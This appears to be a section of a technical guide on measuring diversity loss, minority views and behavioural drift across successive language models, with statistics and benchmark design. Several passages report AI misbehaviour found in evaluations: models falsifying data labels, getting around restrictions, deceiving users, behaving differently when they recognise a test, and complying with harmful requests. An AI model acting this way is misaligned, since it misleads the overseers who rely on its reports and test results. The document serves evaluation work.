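| Prompt | China, in English | China, in Chinese | Germany, in English | Germany, in German |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No country named | 0.812 | 0.837 | 0.841 | 0.861 |
| Country named | 0.836 | 0.859 | 0.861 | 0.877 |
| Country named, with five example distributions | 0.860 | 0.877 | 0.858 | 0.890 |

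Some of the gap in English therefore reflects how the researchers asked rather than what the models failed to learn. Durmus and colleagues found no such benefit from translating questions into Russian, Chinese or Turkish, but they tested only one model and read its token probabilities. Chinese and German are also well-resourced languages, and a model might gain less from a prompt in a language it writes poorly.

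National averages can hide much larger errors about minorities. *Mind the Gap* (Shankar, S P and colleagues, 2026) compared five model families with Pew surveys from 12 Asian countries and territories. The models generally matched public opinion on broad social issues but misrepresented religious views, especially those of religious minorities. Prompts in local languages reduced these errors but did not eliminate them.

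These gaps don't show that recursive training caused a loss. The original human data may have contained little from Myanmar or from religious minorities, and later tuning can widen the gaps. For example, *Cross-lingual Collapse* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning pulled models' reasoning towards the dominant language of pretraining. The shift was small for Chinese and Japanese but severe for Thai and Ukrainian. Attributing a gap to recursion would require comparing later generations with a control that had the same training but no synthetic text.

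### How synthetic data can help

For a language with very little text, refusing all synthetic data could also do harm. *Improving Low-Resource Machine Translation via Round-Trip Reinforcement Learning* (2026) rewarded translation models when English sentences translated into another language and back stayed close to the originals. Translation improved in both directions. In one example in Central Aymara, an Andean language, the score against a human translation rose from 35 to 64. The same kind of round trip produced the copying failure described above, so the method probably requires a model that can already translate a little.

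Human knowledge can also guide the generation. For *DialectLLM* (2026), native linguists checked rules for turning standard American English into other dialects before a model applied them to conversations. The developers did this because models otherwise tend to slip back into standard American English. *Text Generation in Low-Resource Languages Using Human-Curated Vocabularies* (2026) tested generation in Minangkabau and Hitu, two languages of Indonesia. In a Gemini model's Minangkabau text, the share of n-grams that were both valid and unique fell from about 0.32 at 100 sentences to 0.15 at 1,000. Part of that fall was unavoidable as the text grew, but prompts with a human-curated vocabulary kept the share higher throughout.

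Generating more text also makes chance losses less likely. In the opening example, a developer who sampled a million sentences from the first model instead of 10,000 would expect 300 copies of each rare form instead of three. This works only if the model learned the form properly from three examples, and it does not prevent losses caused by sharpening.

Accumulation gives stronger protection because the original three copies stay in the data, but it only protects what someone has recorded. If speakers use a form once in 10,000 sentences, a corpus of 10,000 sentences has a 37% chance of missing it, in which case no later model can preserve the form from that corpus.

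Filtering can also undo the protection that accumulating data provides. Qiao and colleagues proved that variance still shrinks to zero if every round selects the synthetic examples closest to a fixed local target. They reduced the loss of diversity by combining reference data from several organisations without sharing the raw records. Small language communities could perhaps use a similar approach.

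Even without such a filter, synthetic data may help unevenly. *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026) found that accumulated synthetic data strengthened some of a model's mathematical skills and weakened others that were already poor. Repeating the human text more often also has drawbacks. *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) reports that oversampling very small languages adds more noisy text to training and hurts performance.

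### Scores for each group

A group audit should report every group's score before and after recursive training, not only the average or the gap between groups. The main summary is the worst-group change, which is the largest fall in any group's score. For rare forms and views, a ratio is more useful than a difference, because a fall from 2% to 1% matters more than a fall from 50% to 49%.

When an audit covers many groups, the worst-group change can look bad by chance. Suppose an auditor tests 50 groups with 400 answers each from the old and new models, and half of the answers express some view. Even if nothing has changed, that share will appear to fall by about eight percentage points on average in the worst group. The auditor should therefore retest the worst groups with new answers before reporting a loss.

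Auditors should also compare each generation with the original human data. Wyllie and colleagues trained a separate chain of classifiers, each on labels produced by the one before. The classifiers appeared almost 100% accurate and almost perfectly fair when measured against those labels, but their accuracy on the original digit datasets fell by 10–15% over 40 generations.

### Native-speaker checks

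Automatic scores can rank models wrongly in languages the evaluator cannot read. *Mining Large Language Models for Low-Resource Language Data* (2026) compared text from GPT-4o Mini and Gemini in Hausa and Fongbe, two West African languages. Gemini had a higher ratio of different words to total words, mostly because its outputs were shorter. But GPT-4o Mini used 13,895 different words across all its Hausa outputs, while Gemini used 3,977. Neither figure measures whether a speaker would accept the words.

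The test should also be independent of the method that produced the synthetic data. *Metric-Construction Coupling Inflates Measured Synthetic Dialect Recovery* (2026) warns about this overlap in work on Korean dialects. If a developer inserts words from a dialect list and then counts words from the same list, the score will rise even if the sentences sound wrong. Native speakers should judge whether the forms are real and fit the sentence, and who would use them.

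Survey questions need equally careful translation. Shankar and colleagues recruited translators who were either native speakers (about 70%) or proficient. When several translators worked on the same questions, they agreed strongly (Cohen's kappa of 0.82), and a senior bilingual reviewer could settle disputes. The translations cost only $125 in total, so expense is not a good reason to rely on unchecked machine translation.

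### Intersections and sample sizes

A loss may affect only people who belong to two groups at once, such as older speakers of a minority dialect. In Wyllie and colleagues' FairFace classifier chain, older white men became the largest category in the output, although younger white men were the largest in the data. Checks by race or gender alone would have missed this change. Wyllie and colleagues also tried sampling equal numbers from each combination of groups, which did not make the FairFace results fairer because the generator produced too few usable faces from most races.

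The rarer a view or form is, the more answers an auditor needs to detect its decline. The table shows how many answers are needed from each model for an 80% chance of detecting that the view or form's share has halved, at the usual 5% significance level.

| Change in share | Answers per model, for each group |
|---|---|
| 30% to 15% | About 120 |
| 10% to 5% | About 435 |
| 1% to 0.5% | About 4,700 |

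Model answers are easy to generate in large numbers, so an audit's precision is usually limited more by the amount of human reference data. A national survey of 1,000 people includes only about 20 members of a group that makes up 2% of the population. If 30% of those 20 hold a view, the margin of error is about 20 percentage points in either direction. Reducing it to five points would take about 320 members of the group, or 16,000 people in an ordinary random sample. Surveys therefore need to recruit extra people from small groups. Where that isn't possible, an auditor can still compare successive models with each other but should not claim to know how closely any of them matches the group.

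## Tracking diversity and rare behaviours across successive models

To find out whether models are losing rare content, an evaluator has to repeat the same test on successive models. In a laboratory series, a researcher trains each generation on the output of the one before and keeps everything else the same, so a trend probably comes from recursive training. However, the models are usually small, and training only on the previous model's output is probably harsher than real practice. A release series consists of the versions a company publishes, such as OpenAI's models from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.1. People use these models, but the company may change the data, size and tuning at once.

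### Keeping the test the same

Small changes to a test can be mistaken for changes in a model. When *The One-Word Census* asked models to name a gemstone, 30% of the answers were "diamond". When it asked a smaller group of models for "a precious stone", the figure was 88%. *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models* (2026) reports that the output format also affects answer diversity. When Karouzos and colleagues switched a base model from its recommended sampling settings to the ones they applied to every model, its embedding diversity fell by 11% and its EAD by 18%.

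The scoring model and the human reference population also have to stay the same. An evaluator who replaces the judge that labels opinions should rescore older models' saved answers with the new judge.

Gude, Santos-Ríos and colleagues (2026) found in *More Aligned, Less Diverse?* that news paragraphs from newer models varied less in grammar and vocabulary than those from older ones. New York Times paragraphs hardly changed between 2023 and 2025, so a change in news writing does not explain the difference. But the older models were base models that continued a text, while the newer ones were tuned assistants that followed written instructions, so the tuning or the change in prompts could have caused the fall.

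Outside evaluators cannot hold a model's size or hidden instructions fixed, and some services ignore the settings evaluators request. In the census, requesting temperature 0 should have made answers nearly identical, but 47 of 105 services returned answers as varied as before. Default reasoning settings also affect results, since 22 of 25 models that let users switch reasoning off gave more conventional answers with it on.

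A model's behaviour can change even when its name and weights stay the same. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) reports that a Claude model reasoned before answering in 59% of runs in June, but in every run when the researchers later tried to reproduce the June results. Evaluators should therefore record the date, the service and the reasoning setting along with the model's name.

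### Two studies of similarity between releases

*Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (Patel, Crossman and colleagues, 2026) found that models from different providers are producing increasingly similar outputs. The researchers tested 68 models from 12 providers, released between March 2023 and July 2026. Each model answered 100 open-ended prompts once and listed unusual uses for ten everyday objects, a standard creativity test. The researchers divided the models into nine groups by release date and measured the embedding distance between answers from different providers' models in each group.

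The average distance fell from about 0.50 to below 0.40 on the object test, but only from about 0.34 to just above 0.32 on the open-ended prompts. The trend was downward in all 1,000 repeats of the analysis, each using one randomly chosen model for each provider and period, so it does not depend on a few unusual models. It could still depend on the prompts, because the larger fall comes from only ten objects.

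Qiu and colleagues studied 15 open-weight models from five families, with one release per family in each year from 2024 to 2026. They collected 30 answers per model to each of 279 prompts and compared the answers using 25 metrics. Across successive releases, answers from a single model became more similar on 17 of the 22 metrics that changed significantly. Answers from different models became less similar on 14 of the 21 metrics that changed significantly.

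"Significantly" here means that the change persisted when the researchers resampled the prompts. They did not resample the models, so one unusual family could strongly affect the trend. The metrics also overlap, since two of them measure the use of lists and two measure bold or italic text.

Both changes can happen together. Suppose two models each answer "oak" half the time and "pine" half the time. Any two answers differ 50% of the time, whether they come from the same model or from different ones. If one model's successor always answers "oak" and the other's always answers "pine", two answers from the same successor never differ, and two answers from different successors always do. Someone who uses only one successor sees only one answer, and a later model trained only on that successor's output would lose the other.

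### How the One-Word Census scores a model

The census gave each model its 96 one-word requests, usually eight times each, and compared the answers by exact match. Its main score is answer-choice surprisal, which measures how unlikely a model's answers are among the answers of all the other models. For an answer a, the score in bits is

s(a) = −log₂[(c + 1) / (F + V)]

Here c is the number of times the other models gave that answer, F is their total number of answers in the category, and V is the number of different answers in the category, including those of the model under test. The added 1 keeps the score finite for an answer that no other model gave. A model's overall score is the average over its answers, and each additional bit means its answers are, on average, half as likely.

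Suppose the other models answer "Name a tree" 832 times, 790 of those answers are "oak", and the category has ten different answers in total. "Oak" then scores −log₂(791/842), or 0.09 bits. A tree that the other models name 25 times scores 5.0 bits, and one they never name scores 9.7 bits. A model that answers "oak" seven times and gives one unique answer averages 1.3 bits.

A model can score high without varying its answers, as it would if it answered "larch" all eight times. Claude Fable 5 did repeat itself in one category, choosing gouda as its cheese in all eight runs. The census therefore also counts how many different answers each model gives, and calculates a second score from only the model's most frequent answer in each category. The two scores rank the models similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.90.

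A model's surprisal score depends on the other models, so it could change when only they have changed. To check for this, the census compared the answers that 41 models gave in July 2026 with those they gave in September and October. The average Jensen-Shannon divergence was 0.031 bits per category, compared with 0.028 between random halves of the same data, so the shift over three months was about the size of sampling noise.

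Removing each model's relatives from the comparison barely changed the ranking (rank correlation 0.993). Rankings from two random halves of the categories agreed less well (0.87), so the census can separate groups of models more reliably than it can rank two models with similar scores.

### Comparison with people's answers

For 20 categories, the census also compared the models' answers with published records of people's first answers. The most common answer made up 69% of the models' answers on average, against 36% of people's. The models' answers were more concentrated than people's in 18 of the 20 categories.

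The comparison also identifies some of the missing answers. "Orange" made up 14% of people's first answers for a fruit but only 3 of the models' 828 answers, about a fortieth of its human share. The models can still use the word, so they have become much less likely to give it as an answer rather than lost the information.

The two groups are not exactly matched. The people were American undergraduates around 2004, and two-thirds of them named the United States as their country, which shows how much the choice of population can matter. They also listed as many examples as they could, while each model gave a single word. Pooling eight answers per model also mixes within-model and between-model diversity. When the census instead counted one vote per model in 14 categories, the effective number of answers was 2.2 for models and 8.9 for people.

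### Trends within six lineages

The census compared 58 models in six lineages, each consisting of one provider's successive releases. The table gives surprisal scores for some of the models. A lower score means that a model is more conformist, with answers closer to those of the other models.

| Lineage | Selected scores in bits, oldest release first | Pattern |
|---|---|---|
| GPT | GPT-3.5: 2.06; GPT-5: 1.47; GPT-6.1 Sol: 1.24 | More conformist |
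| Gemini | 2.5 Pro: 2.11; 3.1 Pro: 1.34; 3.6 Flash: 1.13 | More conformist |
| Grok | 4.20: 1.82; 4.3: 1.44; 4.7: 1.20 | More conformist |
| Qwen | 2.5 72B: 1.98; Qwen 3 releases: 1.20 to 1.57 | More conformist |
| Claude | 3 Haiku: 2.29; Opus 4.5: 1.00; Sonnet 5.5: 1.98 | More conformist, then a reversal |
| DeepSeek | V3-0324: 1.61; V3.2: 3.23; V4 Pro: 1.81 | No steady direction |

Across all six lineages, newer releases tended to have lower scores (rank correlation −0.27, p = 0.042). But a lineage can mix small, cheap models with flagships, and when the census compared models only within the same tier, the correlation weakened to −0.12, which could easily be chance (p = 0.42).

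The decline is clearer without Claude (−0.40, p = 0.014), but this is weak evidence because the exclusion was post hoc. Claude's reversal is also uneven, since Sonnet 5 and Opus 5.5 scored only 1.19 and 1.35.

### Why the three studies seem to disagree

| Study | Models in the trend | Comparison | Metric | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and colleagues | 68 open and closed models | Different providers in the same period | Embedding distance | Providers grow closer |
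| Qiu and colleagues | 15 open-weight models | One model with itself, and different families in the same year | 25 measures of content and form | More repetition, but more difference between models on most metrics |
| *The One-Word Census* | 58 models in six lineages | Each model with all other models | Exact match of one-word answers | Four lineages more conformist, no overall trend within tiers |

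The results of the first two studies agree when they use the same kind of metric. Qiu and colleagues also found that the embedding distance between models fell, by 10.0%. But when they matched individual sentences, the distance rose by 9.6%. Whole-answer embeddings mostly reflect the topic, so models may be converging on broad content while differing more in their specific points. Length may explain part of the rise, because differences in answer length between models grew by 31.5%, and sentences in a long answer may have no counterpart in a short one.

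The census records only a model's choice, so wording and length barely affect it. But its score can fall either because a model adopts a more common favourite or because it samples fewer unusual answers. The decline in four lineages is therefore consistent with Qiu and colleagues' finding that models repeat themselves more.

Measured trends also depend on which models are included. Claude alone has a large effect on the census's overall trend, but Patel and colleagues sampled one model per provider in each period, which limits any one provider's influence. Qiu and colleagues' time trend includes no GPT, Claude or Gemini models.

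None of the three studies isolates recursive training as the cause. Newer models may have learned from more synthetic text, but they also differ in size, tuning and default settings. For example, the presence of synthetic data alone can't explain the difference between two DeepSeek models. DeepSeek trained V3-0324, a chat model, on the outputs of its reasoning model R1, and V3-0324 gave eight identical answers in 35 of the 96 categories. V3.2 descends from the same base model and also has synthetic reasoning traces in its ancestry, but it gave eight identical answers in only seven categories.

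### Forecasting the loss of a rare category

A developer can test a training method on a series of models in the laboratory before using it, but running many generations is expensive. Zhang and colleagues reduce that cost with single-generation forecasts that treat recursive training as a chain of probabilities.

In a simplified version, each training set has either enough examples of a rare category or too few. Suppose that, in single-generation trials, a set with enough examples is followed by one with too few 10% of the time, and a set with too few is followed by another with too few 70% of the time. If the series starts with enough examples, the chance of having too few is 10% after one round, 16% after two and 24% after six. If a model trained on too few examples loses the category 80% of the time, and one trained on enough loses it 5% of the time, the risk of loss after six rounds is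 (0.24 × 80%) + (0.76 × 5%), or about 23%. A developer who accepts a risk of at most 20% would need to add more human data.

In the image experiments, these forecasts were off by 4.0 percentage points on average after 5,694 training runs. Estimates from complete six-generation series were off by 6.4 points even after 18,816 runs.

The forecasts work only for the training method used in the trials. In one case, adding noise to the synthetic images raised the measured risk from 8.9% to 35.4%, while a forecast from trials without noise predicted 8.8%. Companies often change their methods between releases, so a forecast for one release may not apply to the next. The forecasts also failed for an unstable model, but a short series of trials can identify models of this kind. In the unstable model, the share of typical examples within the rare category fell by 18% between the third and fifth rounds,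 compared with 2% to 7% for the others.

### Drift indices and harmful outputs

A drift index combines several kinds of change into one number. Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *SAHOO*, proposed the Goal Drift Index:

GDI = 0.38 × meaning + 0.29 × distribution + 0.21 × structure + 0.12 × vocabulary

Each term measures how far the current answers have moved from the first ones, and a total above 0.44 raises an alarm. The researchers set the weights and threshold using 18 tasks. In the main tests, which covered code, mathematics and truthfulness, the average index was between 0.32 and 0.35.

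In these tests, a model revised its answers in response to prompts. The paper describes no retraining between cycles, so the tests are not evidence about recursive training. The paper also gives inconsistent figures for the share of tasks that stabilised, 27.5% in one place and 91.5% in another.

The index would be poor at detecting the loss of an opinion. Suppose a reply switches from supporting a tax to opposing it in almost the same words, so that the two versions have a cosine similarity of 0.9. The meaning term is half of 1 minus the similarity, so the switch adds only 0.38 × 0.05, or 0.019, to the index. Doubling the length and every other structural feature would add 0.21.

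Harmful outputs need to be counted separately. In *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*, Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026) gave the same 726 harmful requests to two releases from each of four model families, and human raters judged the replies. The table shows how often the requests succeeded.

| Earlier release | Later release | Earlier rate | Later rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | GPT-5 | 19% | 27% |
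| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9% | 19% |
| Pixtral 12B | Pixtral Large | 62% | 55% |
| Qwen VL Plus | Qwen Omni | 39% | 34% |

The size of these changes is uncertain. The paper gives different rates for the earlier models elsewhere, and using those would make the GPT and Claude increases larger and remove Qwen's improvement. The number of raters also fell from 17 to 12. The statistical analysis adjusts for differences between raters, but having the later raters score some of the older answers would be a stronger check. The newer GPT and Claude models also refused fewer requests outright, so a tracking study should report refusals separately.

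An average can stay the same while individual outcomes change. *RADE* (2026) therefore measures the share of requests whose outcome differs between consecutive versions, such as a refusal instead of an answer. If two versions each refuse 10% of requests and have no refusals in common, the refusal rate stays the same, but 20% of requests have a different outcome.

### Telling drift from noise

Even an unchanged model gives different answers from one run to the next. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) cites tests in which the same GPT version's answers differed between runs 2.8% or 7.0% of the time. A change of that size between releases could therefore be noise.

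Kaplan fine-tuned two small models on medical advice and varied the share of harmful advice. A Qwen model that reasoned before answering looked unchanged until 90% of the advice was harmful. With reasoning off, the same model's behaviour changed steadily as the harmful share rose. In an earlier test of seven traits, the overall score did not change even though two traits shifted clearly. Evaluators should therefore test with reasoning on and off and score each behaviour separately.

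The following rule adapts Kaplan's method to rare views and behaviours:

1. Test the old model twice, a few days apart. The difference between the two results is the noise level.
2. Give the old and new models the same questions in the same week, with the same judge, and calculate the change for each question.
3. Calculate a 95% interval by resampling whole questions, because answers to different wordings of one question tend to agree.
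4. Report drift only if the interval excludes zero, the change exceeds the noise level, and a set of fresh questions shows a change in the same direction.
5. Otherwise, report the largest loss that the interval allows instead of claiming that nothing changed.
6. Repeat the comparison with the first model in the series.

Suppose the average share of a minority view falls from 10% to 7% across 100 questions. If the changes on individual questions have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the 95% confidence interval for the average change runs from a loss of 5 points to a loss of 1. If two tests of the old model differ by only half a point and fresh questions show a similar fall, the fall is drift. If the share had fallen by only 1 point, the interval would run from a loss of 3 points to a gain of 1, so the view could have lost almost a third of its share without the test detecting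 it.

Comparing each release with the first model catches slow losses. If each release loses 5% of the view's remaining share, the share falls by only half a point at the first step, which this test would miss. After ten releases it has fallen by 4 points to 6.0%, a drop large enough to detect.

The evaluator should also check that the test can detect a known loss. A simple way is to replace half of the minority answers in a saved set with majority answers and see whether the test detects the change.

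### A schedule for repeated tests

Testing only at launch can miss unannounced changes. Kaplan describes a study by Kirgis and colleagues that tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, and found that the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed, although the model's name had stayed the same. Waiting too long to test is also risky, because companies withdraw old models. Three of the 44 models in the earlier census were no longer available about three months later.

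| When | What to do |
|---|---|
| Before a laboratory series | Measure the noise level, test for a known loss, and run single-generation trials |
| After every generation | Count each rare view and behaviour in several independent runs, and compare with the human data |
| At every release | Run the full test on the old and new models in the same week, with reasoning on and off |
| Every month between releases | Repeat a short fixed test to catch unannounced changes |
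| Every year | Add fresh questions and new survey data, but keep the old ones for comparison |
| Before a model's withdrawal | Run the full test once more and save every answer |

Some of the fixed questions should remain private, because a developer who knows them can train a model to give varied answers to those questions without making its other answers more varied.

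## Adding these measures to an alignment benchmark

An alignment benchmark tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Laboratories publish many of their results in system cards, which accompany a model's release. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) covers malicious use, loss of control, and dual-use abilities such as cyberattacks and manipulation. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports how often the model gets around restrictions, deceives users or causes damage in simulated workplaces. Its sections on safety, alignment and monitoring include no measure of output diversity or agreement with surveyed opinion.

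Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 has no section on loss of output diversity or loss of rare behaviours. The closest is its test of political balance, which uses 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. The test also checks whether replies acknowledge other views, but it does not compare the range of views in the replies with the range among the public.

Both companies look for rare outputs, but mainly harmful ones. For example, Anthropic's behavioural audit runs about 4,100 sessions per model, and a judge model scores each session on several dozen behaviours. These tests can show that unwanted outputs have become rarer, but not that the model still produces minority views or unusual correct answers.

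The same diversity score can be good on one task and bad on another, so an alignment benchmark cannot include one without accounting for the task. For example, Anthropic's audit scores "behavior consistency", which is how similarly a model behaves when the auditors repeat a scenario. High consistency is reassuring when the model refuses to leak data every time, but it is mode collapse when the model tells the same story every time.

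### Where variety is wanted

*Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2025) sorts tasks into eight types by which differences between replies matter to a user. The table gives the paper's types and examples, and adds a suggested benchmark target for each type.

| Task | Example | What may differ | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| One correct answer | Name the largest Spanish-speaking country | Nothing | The correct answer every time |
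| Several correct answers | Name a Spanish-speaking country | The answer | Many correct answers and no wrong ones |
| Random choice | Roll an imaginary six-sided die | The result | Each number about one time in six |
| Problem with one solution | Count the divisors of 196 | The method | The correct result by several methods |
| Open problem or design | Design a comfortable room that uses little energy | The approach | Several workable approaches |
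| Factual explanation | Explain why Isaac Newton is famous | The perspective | Different emphases but no false facts |
| Creative writing | Tell a riddle | The creative elements | About as many ideas as people produce |
| Advice or opinion | Suggest a Mother's Day gift | The view | The views people hold, including chosen rare ones |

Harmful requests need a ninth type, where every reply should be safe but the wording may vary.

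To check the approach, Jain and colleagues asked people whether 105 pairs of replies differed meaningfully. Model judges given the task type had rank correlations of 0.90 to 0.94 with the majority human judgement, compared with 0.78 for embedding distance and 0.60 for the NoveltyBench classifier. The study had only 15 pairs per task type and no mathematics problems, so the exact figures are uncertain.

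The benchmark's designers should label the task types themselves. When models labelled them, commercial models were right about 85% of the time and open-weight models about half the time. With a wrong label, the benchmark could reward a model for giving several answers to a question that has only one.

### Pass marks, profiles and change limits

A pass mark is a score that every model must reach. It gives a clear decision, and a developer who sets it in advance cannot easily explain away a failure. It suits behaviours where more is clearly better or clearly worse, such as correct advice in an emergency or compliance with harmful requests. But for most kinds of diversity, nobody knows the right level, and a model that starts well above the mark can lose a lot of diversity before it fails.

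Whether a model reaches a pass mark can also depend on how the test scores refusals. OpenAI compared Astra with an expert score of 80% on a test of practical knowledge relevant to biological threats. Astra scored 63%, but 90% when OpenAI counted refusals as correct to avoid underestimating the danger. A similar problem arises in a survey test when a model declines to choose an option, so the test's designers must specify how to count refusals.

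A profile reports each measure separately, with no overall mark. Schaeffer and colleagues propose such a profile, which they call a "model collapse profile", because a model can get worse in some ways and not in others. A profile would show that a model has lost a view when an average would hide the loss, but it doesn't oblige anyone to act, and a developer can draw attention to the favourable results. Long profiles also produce false alarms. With 20 independent measures, each tested at the 5% level, there is a 64% chance that at least one will appear to change when none has.

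A change limit restricts how much worse a model may be than its predecessor. Setting one doesn't require knowing the right level of diversity, and comparisons between models are often more reliable than absolute scores. Anthropic says it uses its audit mainly to compare models because the absolute scores depend on which scenarios the audit includes.

A limit on change from the previous model misses losses that happened earlier. If the previous model had already lost a view, its successor can lack that view too and still pass. Small losses also add up over a series of models, so each model should be compared with the first in the series as well as the previous one. The limit also needs exceptions for content that the developer removes on purpose.

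A benchmark can combine pass marks for serious harms and rare emergencies, limits on change in the views and behaviours chosen for protection, and a published profile of everything else.

### How many replies a test needs

Measuring a change in a rare behaviour takes far more replies than seeing it once. By the rule of three expected copies, about 3/p replies are enough to see a behaviour that appears in a share p of replies. To detect a fall from p₁ to p₂ with 80% power at the 5% significance level, an evaluator needs about this many replies from each model:

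n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

For a rare behaviour whose frequency halves, this comes to about 47/p₁.

| Frequency of the behaviour | Replies to see it once | Replies per model to detect a halving | Replies per model to detect a 90% fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 4,700 | 1,060 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 47,000 | 10,600 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 470,000 | 107,000 |

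OpenAI ran a comparison of about this size, giving Astra and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol the same 54,218 past tasks from its employees' use of Codex, its coding tool. An automatic monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. With 10,000 tasks, the same rates would have produced about 6 and 13 flags, too few to tell whether the models differed.

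Small tests can miss rare behaviours. The outside tester Apollo Research found that Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs of a simulated research task. Apollo gave the earlier model only 100 runs, which was enough because it falsified labels in 36 of them. With only 100 runs of Astra, Apollo would have had an 84% chance of seeing no falsification. Astra falsified no labels in 20,000 runs of another version of the task, but even that result is consistent with a rate of up to about one in 6,700.

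The formula assumes independent replies, but replies to the same prompt tend to be alike. If an evaluator collects 100 replies to each of 470 prompts, and replies to the same prompt have a correlation of 0.05, the 47,000 replies carry as much information as about 7,900 independent ones. It is therefore better to use more prompts with fewer replies to each, and to give both models the same prompts.

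### Spending fewer samples

The most effective way to reduce the number of replies needed is to use prompts that make the behaviour more common. If a behaviour appears in 5% of replies to selected prompts, about 900 replies per model are enough to detect whether that rate has halved. The result then applies to those prompts, not to ordinary use. OpenAI builds some of its safety tests from conversations that its existing models handled badly, and warns that the error rates do not represent ordinary traffic.

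Selecting prompts that the old model failed can also favour the new model. The old model may have failed some of them partly by chance, so the new model will tend to score better on them even if the two are equally good. The evaluator should therefore collect new replies from the old model too, and include prompts that neither model helped to select.

When answers are short and the developer reveals token probabilities, the evaluator can read a rare answer's probability directly. For longer replies, an evaluator with access to the weights can use Angell and colleagues' sampling method.

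Pooling similar behaviours also reduces the number of replies needed. Twenty rare views that each appear once in 1,000 replies together make up 2% of replies, and a benchmark can detect a halving of that combined share with about 2,300 replies per model. But the total could stay level while one view disappears and another doubles. Pooling is therefore useful as an early warning, but the views that matter most still need separate counts.

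An evaluator can also test in two stages, first with a small sample of replies for every behaviour, then with a large sample only for behaviours that appear to have changed. As in a group audit, the second stage must use new replies. A behaviour that shows no change in the small sample may still have declined.

### Ways to game the score

Once a diversity score affects a release, a developer has a reason to raise it without making the model more useful.

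A higher temperature makes both rare answers and mistakes more common. On a question with two possible answers, a temperature of 1.5 would raise the probability of a rare answer from 3% to 9%. On another such question, it would lower the probability of the correct answer from 95% to 88%. Jain and colleagues found that higher temperatures and general requests for variety produced about two different answers in five replies to questions with one correct answer. The benchmark should therefore use the settings that users get, and penalise a model for giving different answers to single-answer questions.

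Random answers raise diversity scores and can also raise agreement scores, so the evaluator should apply the correction for uniform guessing described earlier. The evaluator can also add an option that no sensible respondent would choose, such as an answer to a different question. With four real options, a random guesser would choose the added one 20% of the time.

For free text, the evaluator should remove invalid replies before scoring diversity. Qiu and colleagues removed irrelevant and incomplete replies, then dropped 21 of their 300 prompts because at least one model had too few valid replies left. The evaluator should report how many replies expressing each view were removed, in case the filter is wrongly rejecting unusual opinions.

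**Training on the survey.** A developer can teach a model the published answers to a survey. An evaluator who keeps some questions private, as in repeated tests of successive models, can detect this by comparing results on the two sets. If agreement rises by 0.06 on the published questions but only 0.01 on the private ones, most of the gain probably comes from training on the survey. If both rise equally, the model has learned something more general. OpenAI takes a similar precaution in its tests of attacks on safety training. Half of the prompts come from an attacker model that wrote none of the training data, and OpenAI created some of its other alignment tests only after Astra's training had finished.

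A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. In the Codex comparison, Astra's written reasoning showed signs of recognising a test in 9.6% of cases, against 2.8% for the earlier model. OpenAI repeated the comparison without those cases and found a similar improvement, with 57% fewer serious flags, compared with 53% fewer with all cases included. Diversity tests can use the same check, but only for models whose reasoning the evaluator can read.

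A model could also mention every view in every reply, which would make its answers long and less useful. OpenAI faces a similar problem when scoring answers to health questions, because longer answers have more chances to earn points. It subtracts points for answers above 2,000 characters, which lowered Astra's score on one test from 68.2 to 64.7. A coverage score for balanced replies needs a length penalty too.

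### What to disclose about synthetic data

A benchmark can measure a loss, but outsiders need information about the training data to judge whether recursive training could have caused it. OpenAI's description of Astra's data mentions "diverse datasets" and filtering to reduce personal information, but does not give the share of synthetic data. Google DeepMind's model card, *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026), describes the training dataset only by noting that the model is based on Gemini 3.6 Flash.

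More specific questions are possible. The form that Google completed for its Gemma 4 models has a separate section on AI-generated training data. In response to a question on the form about user data, Google said it trains AI models on data such as users' chats with its Gemini apps. These chats include a model's replies, so they could be another source of model-written text. In Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report*, part of a project that scores developers' openness, Google scored zero on a question about the five largest sources of usage data.

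For recursive training, a developer should disclose:

- the synthetic share of the data at each stage of training, with an estimate for model-written web pages;
- which models wrote the synthetic data, and whether those models had themselves trained on model output;
- whether the original human data is still in the training set, and how much new human data the developer added;
- the temperature and the kinds of prompts used to generate the data;
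- which verifier selected the data, and what share of each important view or language it accepted;
- how the developer handles model replies in user chats.

The figures must be separate for each training stage. If a developer trains on 6 trillion tokens and 1 billion of them are synthetic, the overall share is below 0.02%, but those tokens could make up all of the SFT data. A company that considers exact figures a trade secret could publish ranges and show the details to an outside auditor.

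### A worked report

The following report covers an invented assistant and its successor. Before testing, the developer chose 12 minority views to protect, and surveys showed how many people held each. The successor may lose at most a quarter of any view's share of default answers. It fails if the whole 95% interval for the loss is above that limit and passes if the whole interval is below it. If the interval includes the limit, the developer collects more answers.

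| Measure | Old model | Successor | Rule | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers to single-answer questions | 86% | 90% | No fall of more than 1 point | Pass |
| Different answers in five replies to those questions | 1.1 | 1.1 | At most 1.2 | Pass |
| Correct advice in rare emergencies | 91% | 93% | At least 90% | Pass |
| False reports of finished work | 0.10% | 0.05% | At most 0.15% | Pass |
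| Average agreement with surveyed opinion | 0.86 | 0.89 | No fall of more than 0.01 | Pass |
| Effective number of ideas in stories | 3.1 | 3.3 | Report only | n/a |
| Average default score for the 12 views | 0.62 | 0.66 | Report only | n/a |
| Share of answers advising that ageing parents move in with their children | 6.0% | 2.4% | At least 75% of the old share | Fail |
| Steered score for the same view | 0.91 | 0.89 | Report only | n/a |

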